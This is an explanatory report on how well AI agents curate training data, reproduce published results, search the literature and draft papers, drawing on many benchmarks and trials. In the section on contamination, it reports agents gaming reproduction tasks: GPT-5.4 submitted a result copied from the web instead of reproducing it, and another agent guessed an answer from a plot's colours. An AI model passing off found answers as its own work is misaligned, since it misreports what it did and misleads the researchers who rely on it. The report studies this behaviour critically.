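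The agents ran this process reliably, causing fewer than ten crashes in over 500 attempts. They were much worse at exploring new approaches. In one session, only two of Claude Code's ten attempts tried a new way of selecting examples, and most of the others changed how many examples came from each source. Giving the agents papers to consult didn't help much, but when Kang and colleagues required every attempt to cite and adapt a published method, an agent beat the published baselines with a tenth as much data.

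Improving several skills together is harder. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents collect data over five rounds to improve small models in maths, code, finance, medicine and science. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, raised scores on unseen questions by an average of 2.3 points in its best round. By the last round, all three of its models were worse at maths than at the start. In seven of nine combinations of agent and model, the best round came before the last, so someone has to know when to stop. *RSIBench-Data* (2026) also found that agents often improve on their first attempt but can't do so consistently.

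Agents are even worse at writing new training tasks. In *AutoDataBench*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five agents to write tasks that a particular model would solve only some of the time, because models learn little from tasks that are far too easy or too hard. Only 15% to 25% of the tasks were at a suitable difficulty, and no agent scored above 20 out of 100 when given 45 minutes per task. This fits with the 29% success rate of OpenAI's agents at building training and evaluation environments.

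### Choosing, reading and licensing data

People still have to decide what counts as good data. Lowering FineWeb-Edu's threshold from 3 to 2 would keep 5.4 trillion tokens instead of 1.3 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). Changing the definition of quality can matter even more. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared FineWeb-Edu's classifier with DCLM's, which looks for informative text, and found only 368 websites in both classifiers' top 1,000. An agent can train a model on each version and compare the scores, but someone has to choose which scores matter.

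Reading samples of the data can expose mistakes that the scores don't explain. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots of the web, which barely improved their models. They then trained one model on the text they had kept from an old snapshot and another on the text they had removed from it, and the model trained on the removed text did better. When they read some of each, they saw that the kept text had more adverts and incoherent lists of keywords. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately worked much better. An agent could have run all of these experiments, but a person first had to doubt that removing more duplicates always helps.

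People also still have to make the legal decisions. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) records the licence of each source in a multilingual training set, including several French government collections. An agent can compile such a list quickly, but if a website's terms don't mention AI training, someone at the organisation has to decide whether to use its text and take responsibility for that decision.

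## Reproducing published results

Once the data are ready, a researcher usually needs a baseline, an existing method to compare her own with. The comparison is fair only if both methods use the same data, test questions and computing budget, so she often has to run the old method herself instead of copying the number from the original paper. If its authors released their code, she can rerun it. Otherwise she has to rebuild the method from the paper's description. She may then want to extend it, for example by trying it on a new kind of data.

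Agents have become very reliable at rerunning code that works. They are much less reliable at rebuilding a method or extending it.

### Rerunning the authors' code

People often fail to reproduce results when they rerun someone else's code. In *CORE-Bench*, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) looked at a 2022 challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce machine learning papers. The volunteers fully reproduced only 18 of 28 papers with code and data, and in six cases they couldn't fully reproduce the results even after talking to the authors. Typical problems include unlisted library versions and old libraries that don't work on new hardware.

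CORE-Bench tests whether agents can do this job. It covers 90 papers from computer science, medicine and social science, with three tasks for each:

- **Easy:** the agent receives the output of a finished run and has to find particular results in it.
- **Medium:** the agent also has to run the code, using a Dockerfile, a recipe for recreating the right software environment.
- **Hard:** the agent gets the code and a file of instructions, but no Dockerfile. It has to install everything and work out which command to run.

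To pass a task, an AI agent must correctly answer every question about a paper, such as what accuracy a model reached after ten passes through the data. In September 2024, the best agent passed 60% of the easy tasks and 21% of the hard ones.

Some programs give slightly different results each time, so Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval:

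$$\bar{x} \pm t\,s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the $n$ runs, $s$ is their standard deviation and $t$ is 4.30 for three runs. If the runs give 71.2, 71.5 and 71.8, any answer from about 70.0 to 73.0 counts as correct. But if all three give exactly 71.5, $s$ is zero and the interval shrinks to that single number, so an agent that reports the unrounded value, 71.4983, fails.

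### How the score reached 95%

Anthropic cites CORE-Bench as evidence of fast progress because agents went from scoring about 20% in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. Models improved a lot in that time, but the last part of the rise happened without a new model. The benchmark's developers describe this last part in a December 2025 post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. They had tested Claude Opus 4.5 with their own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code and noticed several errors in the grading.

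| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Score on the hard tasks |
|---|---|
| With the developers' scaffold | 42% |
| With Claude Code | 78% |
| With Claude Code and corrected grading | 95% |

The better setup therefore accounts for 36 of the 53 points and the corrected grading for 17. Claude Code didn't help every model, so the choice of model still mattered. Opus 4.1 scored 51% with the developers' scaffold and 42% with Claude Code.

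Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, later read the agents' logs and found errors in 15 of the 45 hard tasks. They also found 20 tasks in which an agent could get the answer without reproducing anything, usually because one of the files already contained the result. They repaired or removed these tasks and added new ones. On the resulting 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100% and several others missed only one. The best agents also scored 100% on 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. The high scores therefore reflect a real ability to reproduce results, at least with code that someone has already managed to run.

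*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that CORE-Bench takes its papers from CodeOcean, a site for runnable research code, which biases it towards projects that reproduce. Siegel and colleagues, who created the benchmark, also left out any code that took more than 45 minutes to run. A researcher who downloads a five-year-old project from GitHub will probably have more trouble reproducing its results.

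In the logs, agents that found the cause of a problem and fixed it succeeded 95% of the time, while agents that abandoned the original code and wrote their own version succeeded 68% of the time. The gap was just as large on the 26 tasks where different runs had tried both approaches, which suggests that it isn't only because agents rewrite code when the problem is hard. In one run, Opus 4.5 couldn't install an R package, so it rewrote the analysis with different data preparation and got the wrong value.

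### Time saved when the code is available

Nadgir and colleagues ran one of the few randomised trials on a real research task. Five people with master's degrees in data science tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, half of them from machine learning. They made 25 attempts by hand and 25 with Codex running GPT-5.4.

The manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as the sessions with the agent. This probably understates the difference, because five manual sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with the agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with Codex, the agent needed no help after a person started it. The participants found the agent most useful for setting up software and running the code.

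The 2.11 figure compares the length of whole sessions, including any waiting, so the speedup in working time could be larger for a researcher who does something else while the agent runs.

The trial was small, and the participants co-wrote the study, so they knew what it was meant to measure. The machine learning papers had all won awards, so their code may have been better than usual. The trial is still much stronger evidence than a survey, and the agent did the slow part of the job.

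The computing is also cheap. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists a total cost of $87 for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code on all 45 papers, or about $1.94 per paper.

### Rebuilding a method from the paper

If there is no code, the agent has to write a working program from the paper's description. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested this at OpenAI with 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference. Agents could search the web but not use the authors' code or anyone else's reproduction of the paper. After each attempt, the testers ran the agent's program on a fresh machine, so that the agent couldn't pass by typing in the results itself.

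An author of each paper helped write its rubric, a tree that divides the reproduction into smaller and smaller requirements. The 20 rubrics end in 8,316 items, each of which an agent passes or fails. The agent's final score is the weighted share of items it passes. Each item tests whether the code looks correct, whether the experiment ran or whether the result matches the paper.

Grading one attempt took a human expert tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues graded with a language model, o3-mini, for about $66 per paper. Measured against human grades, o3-mini had an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. Its score was higher for grading results (0.94) than for grading code (0.72).

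In the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4% when the scaffold stopped it from ending the task early. Eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning also attempted some of the papers, and they could use AI assistants. On three papers, their best attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. At first o1 was ahead, but it made little progress after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day.

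| Who did the work | Code items passed | Experiments run | Results matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1 with 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| People, best of three attempts (three papers) | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

The agents earned nearly all their points by writing code that looked right, but they hardly ever got it to reproduce the paper's results. The human experts also matched fewer than one result in ten.

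### What the newer scores cover

Models have improved a lot since then, but Qwen's developers report their 93.0% score on Code-Dev, the version of PaperBench that doesn't run the code. Starace and colleagues found that o1's scores on Code-Dev correlated only weakly with its scores on the full test (0.48, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Code-Dev also uses only the kind of item that their AI grader judged least accurately.

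Two tests from 2026 have agents run the experiments, though mostly outside machine learning. *PRBench* (2026) has 30 tasks based on physics papers. The best agent scored 34%, and no agent fully reproduced a paper. Agents often understood the method but didn't reproduce the paper's numbers.

*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) is more recent and tests ten combinations of model and scaffold, with GPT-6 Astra among the models. Its 93 tasks come from fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics, and each requires the agent to reproduce a key experiment. The best combination earned 59% of the points on average but scored above 90%, the threshold for a full reproduction, on only 13 tasks. Agents often built and ran a reasonable model, then failed to show that its results supported the paper's claim.

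These agents had to use specialised scientific software, so they would probably do better on machine learning papers. But the gap between 59% and 14% matters for any baseline. A program with 59% of its parts right is a useful draft for a researcher who can repair it, but she can't compare anything with it until she has repaired it.

### How a near match can hide a mistake

Even a good paper leaves out details needed to reproduce its results. Starace and colleagues chose papers that seemed to contain enough information, but they still had to write an addendum to each one with clarifications from its authors.

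Small choices can matter too. One PaperBench item requires a program to sort rewards into 32 bins by scaling each reward to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down. The highest possible reward then lands in bin 32, a 33rd bin, while all lower rewards land in bins 0 to 31. Whoever writes the code has to notice this and decide how to handle it.

Suppose the paper on near-duplicates that the researcher found has no published code. It reports that removing near-duplicates from the training data raised a small model's accuracy on 10,000 arithmetic problems from 59.4% to 62.4%. To rebuild the experiment, an agent has to guess several details (all invented for this example).

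| Detail missing from the paper | What the authors did | What the agent guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How similar two documents must be to count as near-duplicates | 80% | 99%, which removes little except exact copies |
| How to mark an answer | The final number must be right | The right number may appear anywhere |
| Which saved copy of the model to test | The best on a separate set of problems | The last one |

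The agent's model scores 62.1%. With 10,000 problems, chance alone typically moves a score by about half a point, so this looks like an excellent match. But two mistakes have cancelled out. The filter removes too little, which lowers the score, while the generous marking raises it. Running the experiment without the filter exposes the problem:

| Version | Without the filter | With the filter | Gain |
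|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 59.4% | 62.4% | 3.0 points |
| Agent's version | 61.6% | 62.1% | 0.5 points |

The paper's claim was about the gain, and the agent has reproduced only a sixth of it. A researcher who checked only the final score would miss the error in her baseline. If she judged her own method strictly, she could reject a real improvement. It is worth asking an agent to reproduce at least one of the paper's comparisons as well as its best score, and to list every detail it had to guess. She can check a list of ten guesses in a few minutes, and can often settle the important ones by emailing the paper's authors.

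### Extending a paper

When the researcher applies the filter to word problems, she no longer has a published number to compare with. If the gain disappears, the method may not work on word problems, or the agent may have made a mistake.

This is one reason extensions are hard for agents even when they start with the original code. RExBench gave agents that code, and the best agent completed about a third of the extensions. Agents fully reproduced only 14% of the PAPERBENCHX tasks, but this difference doesn't show that extending is easier than rebuilding, because RExBench agents began with a working program and the two benchmarks drew their tasks from different fields.

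*NatureBench* (2026) instead tests whether agents can match or beat a published paper's best result on the same scientific problem. This gives a clear target, but an agent could reach it with a method unrelated to the paper's, so the benchmark is a better test of solving a problem than of building on someone else's idea. A higher score from a different method wouldn't help a researcher who wants to know why the paper's method works.

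### Answers the model may already know

A model that saw a paper's code in training can reproduce the paper partly from memory, a problem called contamination. The original code for almost all of the PaperBench papers is online. Starace and colleagues thought the models of early 2025 were probably trained too early to have learned it, but warned that later models might. The papers are from 2024, so the models of 2026 have probably seen many of them, along with other people's discussions and reproductions. Some of the rise in Code-Dev scores could therefore be due to memory.

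Blocking websites doesn't stop a model from using files it remembers from training. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses and disqualified 10 of 646 runs, but that search can't detect a remembered file.

Agents can also find an answer without doing the work. In one CORE-Bench task, an agent could guess a plotted line's label from its colour, because a common plotting library uses colours in a fixed order. In another run, GPT-5.4 couldn't find the data, so it searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number it found. It failed only because the number belonged to a different experiment.

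PAPERBENCHX keeps 81 of its 93 tasks secret. This protects the grading criteria and reference solutions, though models may still have been trained on the published papers. PAPERBENCHX also reruns every submitted program from scratch and grades only what that run produces.

Contamination makes a test score less informative, but it doesn't necessarily harm the researcher. If she needs a famous baseline, a model that has memorised the code may build it faster and fill in missing details correctly. But she may then expect the same performance from an agent working on an obscure paper published last month. A model might also reproduce a popular later version of a method instead of the one in the paper. She can test for memorised results by asking for something the paper doesn't report, such as the accuracy with half the training data, and checking that the number comes from a real run.

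### Time and money for a rebuilt baseline

Rebuilding a paper takes experts at least several days, so an agent could save much more time here than on a rerun, though PaperBench doesn't measure how much. Suppose a researcher would need 48 hours by hand. If she spends one hour instructing an agent and 20 hours finding and fixing its mistakes, the speedup is 2.3x. If the agent guesses badly and the repairs take 50 hours, she spends three hours more than she would have by hand.

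The computing costs less than an expert's time. A 12-hour run of o1 cost about $400 per paper in 2025, as much as four hours of an expert's work at the $100 an hour that Starace and colleagues assume.

A badly rebuilt baseline makes a researcher's own method look better, so she and the agent may both fail to look for the bug. If the agent's version scores well below the published number, it isn't safe to use until someone has explained the difference.

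### What a failed reproduction means

It is tempting to treat an agent's failure as a sign that the paper is wrong. How much it should count depends on how often the agent fails on papers that are right. If $p$ is the chance that a result is sound before the attempt, and $a$ is the agent's success rate on sound results, then after a failure the chance is

$$\frac{p\,(1-a)}{p\,(1-a) + (1-p)}$$

This assumes that the agent never appears to reproduce a false result. Suppose the researcher starts out 80% confident in a paper.

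| Agent's success rate on sound results | Her confidence after a failure |
|---|---|
| 95% | 17% |
| 60% | 62% |
| 14% | 77% |

A 95% success rate is realistic for rerunning tidy code like that in CORE-Bench, so a failure there deserves attention, although the problem may lie in the code rather than the finding. For rebuilding, the rate may be closer to the one in the bottom row. Experts had produced a working solution for every PAPERBENCHX task before any agent tried it, so the agents were at fault on the 71 of 93 tasks that none of them fully reproduced.

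Attempts to reproduce a result can also fail for reasons unrelated to the science. CORE-Bench had to drop one task because a dataset had disappeared from the web. In the randomised trial, nobody got a usable result for one of the award-winning papers, with or without an agent.

Agents' own assessments are not much help in judging reproductions. When Nadgir and colleagues asked agents how confident they were in their answers, the average was 32%, although 93% of the runs were correct. The agents were also no better than chance at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. *PaperRepro* (2026) tested agents that rate how well social science papers reproduce. The best system gave the right rating for 51% of all papers and 33% of the hardest ones.

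A specific discrepancy is much better evidence than a failed attempt to reproduce a result. If the agent finds that a paper's code marks answers differently from how the paper describes, the researcher can change that line and see whether the result still holds.

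## Searching the literature

Researchers search the literature to find published results they can reproduce or compare with their own, to learn about unfamiliar fields, to check whether anyone has already tried an idea, and to write surveys. Deep research tools, which are AI agents that run many searches for one question and write a report with references, can help with all of these tasks. They explain topics well, but they still miss most of the papers an expert would include in a survey.

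### How a deep research tool works

Suppose the researcher asks how removing near-duplicates from training data affects a language model. A typical tool works like this:

1. **Split the question.** The tool writes narrower queries, such as one about accuracy and one about memorised text.
2. **Search.** It sends them to a search engine or a database of papers.
3. **Select and read.** It ranks the results by relevance and reads the best ones.
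4. **Follow citations.** It looks up the papers that a useful paper cites, and later papers that cite it.
5. **Write and revise.** It drafts a summary with references, looks for gaps and searches again.

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an open system that searches 45 million papers, split into 250-word passages. It retrieves the 100 passages closest to the question and adds results from a keyword search and a web search. A second model then reranks them all. The language model drafts an answer, writes up to three suggestions for improving it, and searches again if any of them concern missing content. Finally, it checks that every claim needing a citation has one.

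OpenScholar doesn't follow citations, which can lead to papers that keyword searches miss. *ScholarQuest* (2026) describes a search for papers that use deep reinforcement learning, a way of training neural networks with rewards, to summarise videos. One agent found 9 of the 11 relevant papers in its first four searches and the last two by following citations. Two other agents found eight and seven of the papers.

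### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of relevant papers that a search finds. Precision is the share of the papers found that are relevant.

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant papers found}}{\text{all relevant papers}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant papers found}}{\text{all papers found}}$$

In an invented example, ten relevant papers exist.

| Search | Papers found | Relevant papers found | Recall | Precision |
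|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 9 | 9 | 90% | 100% |
| Broad | 20 | 10 | 100% | 50% |

With the broad search, the researcher spends 50 minutes skimming ten useless papers, at five minutes each. But if the one paper that the narrow search missed already reports a test of her idea, she could waste three weeks, or 120 hours, repeating it. The extra skimming is worth the time if the chance of repeating that work is more than about 0.7%.

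Nobody has a complete list of the relevant papers for a real question, so most tests of search tools use a published paper's reference list instead. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) warns that these lists are not a ground truth, because people also cite papers for reasons unrelated to the topic, such as to credit software. The tests also count it as a mistake when a tool finds a relevant paper that people overlooked. They therefore probably make the tools look somewhat worse than they are.

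### Answering research questions

AI tools do best when the researcher wants an explanation based on several papers. Asai and colleagues had PhD students and postdocs write 108 answers to questions in their own fields, which included computer science, physics and biomedicine. Sixteen experts then compared these with answers from AI systems. Some of the experts had also written answers, but none judged answers to their own questions.

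| System | Judges preferred the AI's answer | Tie | Judges preferred the expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| OpenScholar with a small model | 51% | 12% | 37% |
| GPT-4o without search | 32% | 14% | 54% |

The judges preferred the answers from OpenScholar with GPT-4o to the experts' answers, or called a tie, 77% of the time. OpenScholar's answers were 2.4 times as long, which may have impressed the judges, but the figure was still 75% for 50 answers that Asai and colleagues shortened to about the length of a human answer. The judges mainly liked how much the answers covered, though some complained that the answers cited outdated or less representative papers. Asai and colleagues caution that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature, according to Nature Asia (2026).

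*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) compared more tools on 100 computer science questions, with a language model marking the answers. The three best tools scored between 85 and 89 out of 100, and OpenAI's Deep Research scored 79. A simple agent with GPT-5 and standard search tools scored 80, so a researcher may not need a specialised product. Ai2, the research institute that led *AstaBench*, also made the highest-scoring tool.

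### Finding all the relevant papers

Scores are much lower when the task is to find a whole set of papers. Bragg and colleagues gave agents 267 descriptions of the computer science papers a user wanted. The best tool scored 39.7 out of 100, and the GPT-5 agent scored 26.4. In Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026), which covers newer models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the top scores rose only moderately for literature tasks but substantially for writing and running code.

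For *DeepScholar-Bench*, Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave AI tools the abstracts of 63 recent papers and asked them to write each paper's related-work section, which describes earlier research on the topic. OpenAI's Deep Research found 19% of the important references in the human versions, more than any other system, and covered 39% of the key facts. But a language model rated its sections better organised than the human versions 86% of the time, so a researcher could easily mistake them for complete.

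Better search would recover only some of the key facts that AI tools miss. When Patel and colleagues gave their own tool all the important references, its coverage of the facts people had thought worth including rose from 31% to only 53%.

Language models also decided which references were important. PhD students in computer science checked a sample of these decisions for Patel and colleagues and agreed with only 66%. The 19% is therefore a rough figure, but other tests have given similar results. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best deep research agent found 21% of the papers that experts had cited in surveys. Three newer agents found up to 25%, mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

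*Inspire* (2026) is closer to the start of a real project, because the agent gets a research problem without its solution and has to find earlier papers that would help solve it. The correct answers come from the references of a later paper that solved the problem, and the agent can't use anything from the three months before that paper appeared. Across 476 computer science problems, the best agent scored 0.284 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards putting the most useful papers near the top of a list of ten. Agents were better at finding one useful paper than at assembling a broader set.

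### Invented and unsupported references

A reference can be wrong because the paper doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the claim. Letting a model search the literature can prevent most references to nonexistent papers. In tests by Asai and colleagues, GPT-4o without search invented 79% of the computer science papers it cited, while OpenScholar, which uses search, invented none with its small model.

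Unsupported claims are harder to prevent. Patel and colleagues measured both whether each citation supports at least part of its sentence and whether every claim in the sentence is supported. Suppose a report states that removing near-duplicates improves accuracy and halves training time, but the paper it cites covers only accuracy. The citation is correct by the first measure, but the sentence fails the second because the claim about training time has no support.

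| What wrote the related-work section | Citations that support part of their sentence | Sentences with full support |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 40% | 14% |
| Simple search agent, GPT-4.1 | 50% | 47% |
| Simple search agent, Claude Opus 4 | 70% | 76% |
| Patel and colleagues' own tool, GPT-4.1 | 79% | 90% |
| People (small sample, checked by hand) | 90% | 85% |

Patel and colleagues' tool filters and ranks its sources before writing, and it did much better than the simple agent with the same model, so the tool's design matters a lot. All of these models date from 2025, so current tools may make fewer errors. A language model checked every row except the last, so the comparison with people is approximate.

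Invented references also get into published papers. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) describes a scan of 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) counts 53 papers containing the 100 invented references, or about 1% of accepted papers. Three to five reviewers had read each of these papers without catching the invented references. GPTZero sells the detector it used, but its staff also checked every reference the detector flagged.

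*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) gives a much higher estimate: about one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers has at least two references that are probably invented. The estimate includes likely cases as well as confirmed ones, and counts references with a substantially wrong author list as invented. Confirming each case can change the count considerably. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined computing education papers and found that most suspicious references were real papers with wrong details or other ordinary irregularities, though it confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026.

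These counts don't show that deep research tools caused the problem. The invented references may have come from a chatbot without search, or from AI that edited the text later. They also don't prove that a paper's experiments are wrong, though they suggest that nobody checked the reference list carefully.

Russinovich and colleagues report that checking whether a paper's references exist cost about four cents per paper in one large scan. At that rate, checking the references in all 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025 would cost about $210. Checking whether a source supports a claim takes much more work, because someone has to read the source.

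### Time saved

There seems to be no published trial that timed machine learning researchers searching the literature with and without a deep research tool. Claims about the hours saved are therefore mostly self-reports or estimates. The closest evidence is a user study of *SciDaSynth*, which uses GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to extract data from papers into tables, a different task from finding papers. People worked more efficiently with it and were about as accurate as without it, with accuracy below 90% either way.

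The experts who wrote answers for Asai and colleagues took about an hour for each, which allows a rough estimate. If a researcher spends five minutes asking a tool the same question and reading its answer, the speedup is 12x. OpenScholar's answers to computer science questions cited about ten papers on average. If she spends three minutes checking each of them, her total rises to 35 minutes and the speedup falls to 1.7x. If she checks only the three that matter most to her project, it is about 4.3x. (The times for reading and checking are invented.)

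### Which searches gain most

AI probably speeds up finding a half-remembered paper the most, because the researcher needs only one result and can usually recognise it from the title or abstract. Ai2's search tool scored 39.7 on finding sets of computer science papers and 90.7 on finding biology papers that contained the answer to a specific question. The fields and scoring differ, but a gap that large suggests finding one particular paper is much easier. *DeepXiv-SDK* (2026) tested this more directly with 50 descriptions that each matched a single paper, and reports that its tool ranked the right paper higher than other academic search tools did. The tool also saves time by checking short previews first and opening the full text only when necessary.

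The gain is probably also large when a researcher enters an unfamiliar field, because even an incomplete overview can teach her the main terms and methods. But a newcomer will find it hard to notice that an important paper is missing. Tools are also poor at identifying the papers that changed a field. In *SciNet* (2026), agents had to find the most novel or most disruptive papers on a topic, and the best systems found only 1.5% and 4.7% of them, respectively, in their first 50 results. The researcher should still read a few of the central papers herself, which someone in the field can point out.

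For a survey, a tool can provide a first list of papers and a possible structure, but its recall is low, so an expert has to do a lot more searching. It can also help summarise the papers, although the best tool Bragg and colleagues tested recovered only about 43% of the content of human-made comparison tables when it already had the papers. The expert has to read the papers to fill in the rest and judge which results deserve space.

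Checking whether an idea is new is the riskiest search to delegate to an AI tool. One matching paper can settle the question, but the tool may find nothing even when such a paper exists. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that someone has already published her idea. If the tool would find such a paper half the time, an empty result lowers that chance to only 18%. If it would find the paper 90% of the time, the chance falls to 4%.

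A tool can miss a matching paper that uses different words from the query. Work on near-duplicates might appear under "deduplication", "redundancy" or "data pruning", so it helps to ask for several searches with different terms. The researcher then needs to read the three or four closest papers in full, because an abstract may omit the experiment that matches hers. If the papers differ only slightly from her idea, she has to judge whether the difference is worth studying.

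## Drafting and editing papers

*AI for Auto-Research* counts writing among the research stages where people have adopted AI most widely. AI probably helps most with correcting language. It helps less with drafting, because researchers have to check the draft's claims against their experiments.

### From outline to reviewers' comments

| Part of the work | What AI does | What the researcher checks |
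|---|---|---|
| Outlining | Proposes an order for the findings | Whether the experiments support the main claim |
| Drafting | Turns notes and results into paragraphs | Every number, and every explanation of a result |
| Polishing | Corrects grammar and shortens sentences | That "may improve accuracy" has not become "improves accuracy" |
| Figures and tables | Writes plotting code and lays out tables | That labels match the data and comparisons are fair |
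| Formatting | Moves the paper to another conference's template | That no footnote, equation or reference has gone missing |
| Answering reviewers | Sorts the comments and drafts replies | That the paper contains every change the replies promise |

An outline fits on a page, so a researcher can check it quickly and discard it easily. Students in *How Software Engineering Students Use LLMs to Write Research Papers* (2026) described language models as brainstorming partners that helped them compare possible directions for a paper.

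Drafts take much longer to check. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member gave Claude Opus 4.5 the data for an article they had already written. The first draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey questions it was meant to cover, and explained results without any evidence. After about forty comments over two rounds of feedback, it still had so many small errors that the staff member would rather have rewritten it from scratch. This was one article and one person's judgement, and stronger models have come out since.

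Polishing is easier to check because the researcher already knows what each sentence should mean. It also seems to be the most common use. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) cites a finding that 80% of the papers that acknowledge ChatGPT's help mention editing and proofreading.

Among figures, plots of results are the easiest to delegate. *AI for Auto-Research* reports that generated plotting code runs successfully more than 90% of the time, though code that runs can still produce a plot with the wrong labels. Diagrams of a method are harder to delegate because a diagram with a misplaced arrow can still look neat. In a test of LaTeX, the typesetting language of most machine learning papers, accuracy fell from 78.8% to 15% as the tasks became more complex.

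Agents can still get tedious formatting work wrong. The Epoch AI staff member usually spends about two hours moving a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter and a website. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text into the newsletter but made up the footnotes. Agents would probably do better with LaTeX papers, which they can edit as text files without clicking through web pages.

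An AI can easily write a reply that promises reviewers a new experiment, but someone still has to run it. *AI for Auto-Research* warns that authors don't always make the revisions they promise in their replies.

AI can also comment on a paper before reviewers see it. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, took 31,020 preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review) and emailed AI feedback on about half of them to their authors. The feedback raised the number of revisions in the following month by 12.55%, but revisions were so rare that this meant only about one more per 200 papers. The effect was statistically clear for authors outside English-speaking countries and for those early in their careers, but not for more established authors. Many authors may never have opened the unsolicited email, so the effect could be much larger for researchers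 who seek feedback.

### Timed experiments

The best-known measurement of time saved on writing used short work documents, such as press releases and delicate emails, rather than research papers. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) asked 444 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and data analysts, to write two of these documents each. A random half could use ChatGPT for the second document. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used it.

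The group with ChatGPT took 17 minutes on average and the other group took 27, a speedup of 1.6x. Grades also rose by 0.45 standard deviations. The published version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023), covers 453 people and gives similar figures, with time falling by 40% and quality rising by 18%.

Much of this saving came from skipping work that a researcher can't safely skip. Of the people with access to ChatGPT, 68% said they had submitted its first output without editing. On average, people kept working for only three minutes after pasting in a large block of text. A researcher who did this with her results section would publish claims she had barely checked. In MIT's *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, Noy himself expects smaller time savings in real work, where people have to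 check facts and write the prompts.

Experiments on academic writing have produced more evidence about the text than about how long it takes to write. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) had 297 people with a background in computer science edit abstracts of published papers. Some received the original abstract and others one by GPT-4o. When they weren't told the source, they changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI versions. Reviewers accepted 71% of the edited AI abstracts and 73% of the edited human ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

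An AI abstract was therefore about as good a starting point as a finished human one, so using it would have saved the time needed to write a draft. But Hazra and colleagues don't compare editing times, and they supplied the research findings, so the participants didn't have to decide what the abstract should claim. People with doctorates edited the AI abstracts more than the human ones. Experienced researchers may notice problems in fluent text that others miss, and so save less time.

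Other evidence is weaker. *Bibby AI* (2026) estimates that the writing tool it describes saves each researcher 7.6 hours a month, with the largest savings per use in converting formats and changing a paper's venue. The developers calculated this from interviews and assumed task times, and have not yet checked it against records of actual use. Requarth, in *From bench to bot*, mentions a chemist who said that ChatGPT cut a job from three days to three hours, but suggests that better quality and less mental effort may matter more than speed. In *Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (2026), graduate students disagreed about whether language models had saved them any time over a whole project.

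Two trials may provide better evidence. *Harnessing GPT for Enhanced Academic Writing* (Ratkovic, 2026) describes a three-day trial with 22 social scientists in which experts rated manuscripts before and after. A trial registered as *AI in Writing*, which runs until April 2027, fixes the ideas, data and analysis before any use of AI, so it should separate help with writing from help with research.

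### More papers per author

Researchers who adopt language models publish more papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues analysed 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024 in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025). They built a detector of AI-written text by comparing the words in human abstracts with those in versions rewritten by GPT-3.5. They treated an author's first flagged paper as the moment of adoption, then compared changes in that author's output with changes in the output of similar authors who had not adopted AI.

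After authors adopted AI, their output was 36% higher on arXiv (which covers physics, mathematics and computer science, among other fields), 53% higher on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% higher on SSRN (mainly social science). The gains were larger for authors who were probably writing in a second language. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained about 40% on arXiv and almost 90% on the other two sites, while those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries gained between 24% and 46%. Names are a crude guide to first language, but we would expect this pattern if AI saves more time for people who find it harder to write in English.

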